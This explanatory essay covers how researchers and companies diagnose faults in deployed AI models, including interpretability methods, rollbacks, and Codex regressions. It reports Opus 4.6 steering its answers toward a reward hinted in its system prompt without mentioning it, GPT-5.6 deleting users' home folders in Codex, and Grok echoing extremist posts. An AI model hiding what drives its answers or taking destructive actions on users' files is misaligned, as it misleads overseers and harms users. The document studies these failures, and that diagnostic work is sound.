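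Researchers can also compare activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Software breaks the activations down into features, recurring patterns that often correspond to something recognizable, such as the Russian language. A feature that is much more active in the newer version than in the older one is a clue to what training changed. To test whether the feature causes the behaviour, researchers strengthen or suppress it and see whether the behaviour changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites work that used this test to identify features responsible for misaligned behaviour.

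Software that compares two versions of a model can create some of the differences it reports. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test on a toy model in which the researchers knew which features the two versions shared. A gap between shared and unshared features appeared when the software looked for 1,024 features among 700 real factors, but disappeared when it looked for 4,096 features among 450.

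A case from Anthropic shows how reading a model's internals can help find the cause of a problem. Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They used one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The two models train together to make the rebuilt activation as accurate as possible, which pushes the descriptions to be informative.

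In one conversation that ended in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian before any plausible clue had appeared. The user later mentioned vodka, but Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to champagne. They found the same pattern in four more conversations, each with a different language. The model behaved as though it had learned to guess the user's "real" native language.

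The researchers suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. Predicting an odd flaw and then finding it is strong support for an explanation, stronger than noticing the flaw first and explaining it afterward. Full proof would require training a copy of the model without those examples.

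The descriptions are better for suggesting causes than for establishing them. They often include false details, such as a book title that appears nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens. They checked their conclusions with other methods, such as changing the prompts and examining the training data.

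### Why a model's own explanation is weak evidence

Investigators can't rely on asking the model why it behaved as it did, although that would be much simpler. The reply is also generated text, and it may not describe the computation that produced the earlier answer. The model usually has no access to its training records or the company's release history either.

In an experiment from the same work, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. It always gave one until they added a line to the system prompt indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. It then almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, so its output didn't reveal the cause. When the researchers changed the activations at one point in the prompt to represent a penalty instead, odd answers became much more common, which showed that the reward had shaped the answers.

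Engadget reports that after the repair, the Grok account told users that a bug involving old code had turned it into an "unwitting echo for extremist posts". This matched xAI's statement but is not further evidence for it, because the model may have repeated the company's explanation, which was on the same social network.

A model's explanation of its own behavior can still be useful as a hypothesis. If a chatbot's explanation is that a line in its system prompt made it rude, engineers can remove the line and check whether the rudeness stops.

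### What a rollback can and can't settle

The faults differ in how long they lasted and in how much the companies have explained:

| Problem | Time until the first fix or withdrawal | Responsible change | Published mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, misrouting | 30 days | Routing error of 5 August 2025 | Partial: no reason given for the worse answers |
| Claude, compiler bug | 9 days | Rewrite of 26 August 2025 | Detailed, but never reproduced on Sonnet 4 |
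| Claude Code, lost reasoning | 15 days | Update of 26 March 2026 | Detailed |
| Claude Code, short answers | 4 days | Prompt line of 16 April 2026 | Little beyond the measured drop |
| Grok | 16 hours | Update of 7 July 2025, according to xAI | Three lines named, no results |
| Goblins | About four months from the first clear signal | No single release | Reward and reused data, mostly from correlations |

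Grok's problem ended soonest, probably because anyone on X could read the posts. The misrouting lasted a month because it affected fewer than 1% of requests at first and only made answers worse.

A rollback was enough to stop most of these faults, as it had been with GPT-4o's sycophancy. Removing a single prompt line from Claude Code also gave good evidence of the cause. xAI made several repairs to Grok at once, so their effects could not show which problem was responsible.

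Stopping a fault without understanding it can cause problems later. Anthropic's workaround of December 2024 was effective for eight months. Engineers then removed it, not realizing that they had explained only part of what it was doing. They later replaced the faulty search, which they could have done before removing the workaround if they had known about it.

Knowing the mechanism matters even more when a behaviour comes from training. OpenAI could retire a personality, but it couldn't remove GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins by restoring an earlier version of its software. It needed to know which reward and which data to change, and until it did, each new model could learn the same habit.

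Sometimes a company finds how a failure happens without naming the release responsible. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files while working in Codex. Thibault Sottiaux explained, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), that the model would try to set up a temporary folder by redefining the variable that points to the user's home folder, then delete the home folder by mistake. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access and turned off its protections.

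That explanation is specific enough to act on, but it rests on "a handful of reports", all of which were about deletions. To find out how much full access raises the risk, OpenAI would also need to know how many sessions with full access ended without a deletion. The statement also leaves open whether earlier models made the same mistake.

### A fault that an inquiry missed

OpenAI's investigation of Codex in October 2025 found several small faults but missed another that was slowing some users' work. Complaints had grown around the launch of GPT-5-Codex on 15 September. According to Tibo, OpenAI's engineers trained statistical models to look for links between how many users came back each hour and details such as their software version, plan and hardware. Some older hardware looked slightly worse in this analysis. The engineers also ran evaluations on each type of hardware, which again showed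 slight problems with the older machines, and OpenAI removed them.

The team compared the exact tokens that reached the model over several months and found that a software change had added two blank lines around the descriptions of Codex's tools, but further analysis suggested they made no difference. The team also used evaluations to rule out web search and two months of changes to the prompt. It did find that Codex got less accurate each time it summarized a long conversation to make room, and that a growing share of sessions involved such summaries.

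*Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the developer johnzfitch, describes another fault that was active throughout October. Codex runs other programs on the user's computer, and some of these rely on environment variables, settings that tell a program where to find the code libraries it needs. From version 0.43, released on 1 October, a security routine deleted several of these variables before Codex started logging. The programs gave no error, but they used slower libraries or ran work on the main processor instead of the graphics chip. In one test, a calculation took 2.7 seconds instead of 0.24.

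The developer showed that the settings were present in the user's own terminal but missing inside Codex, traced the deletion to a particular code change, and wrote a short test that reproduced it. The developer had therefore identified which release introduced the fault and how it happened. OpenAI received the report on 8 January 2026 and merged a fix the next day, after the fault had lasted 100 days. It credited the developer in its release notes.

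The fault can't have caused the complaints from September, and it affected only people whose computers were set up in certain ways. OpenAI's engineers had run evaluations on every version from 0.40 onwards, including the faulty software, without noticing it. Their test machines presumably didn't depend on the deleted settings. The team had also seen Codex retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, and had attributed this to the model's persistence. Some of those tasks may have been waiting for programs that the missing settings had slowed down.
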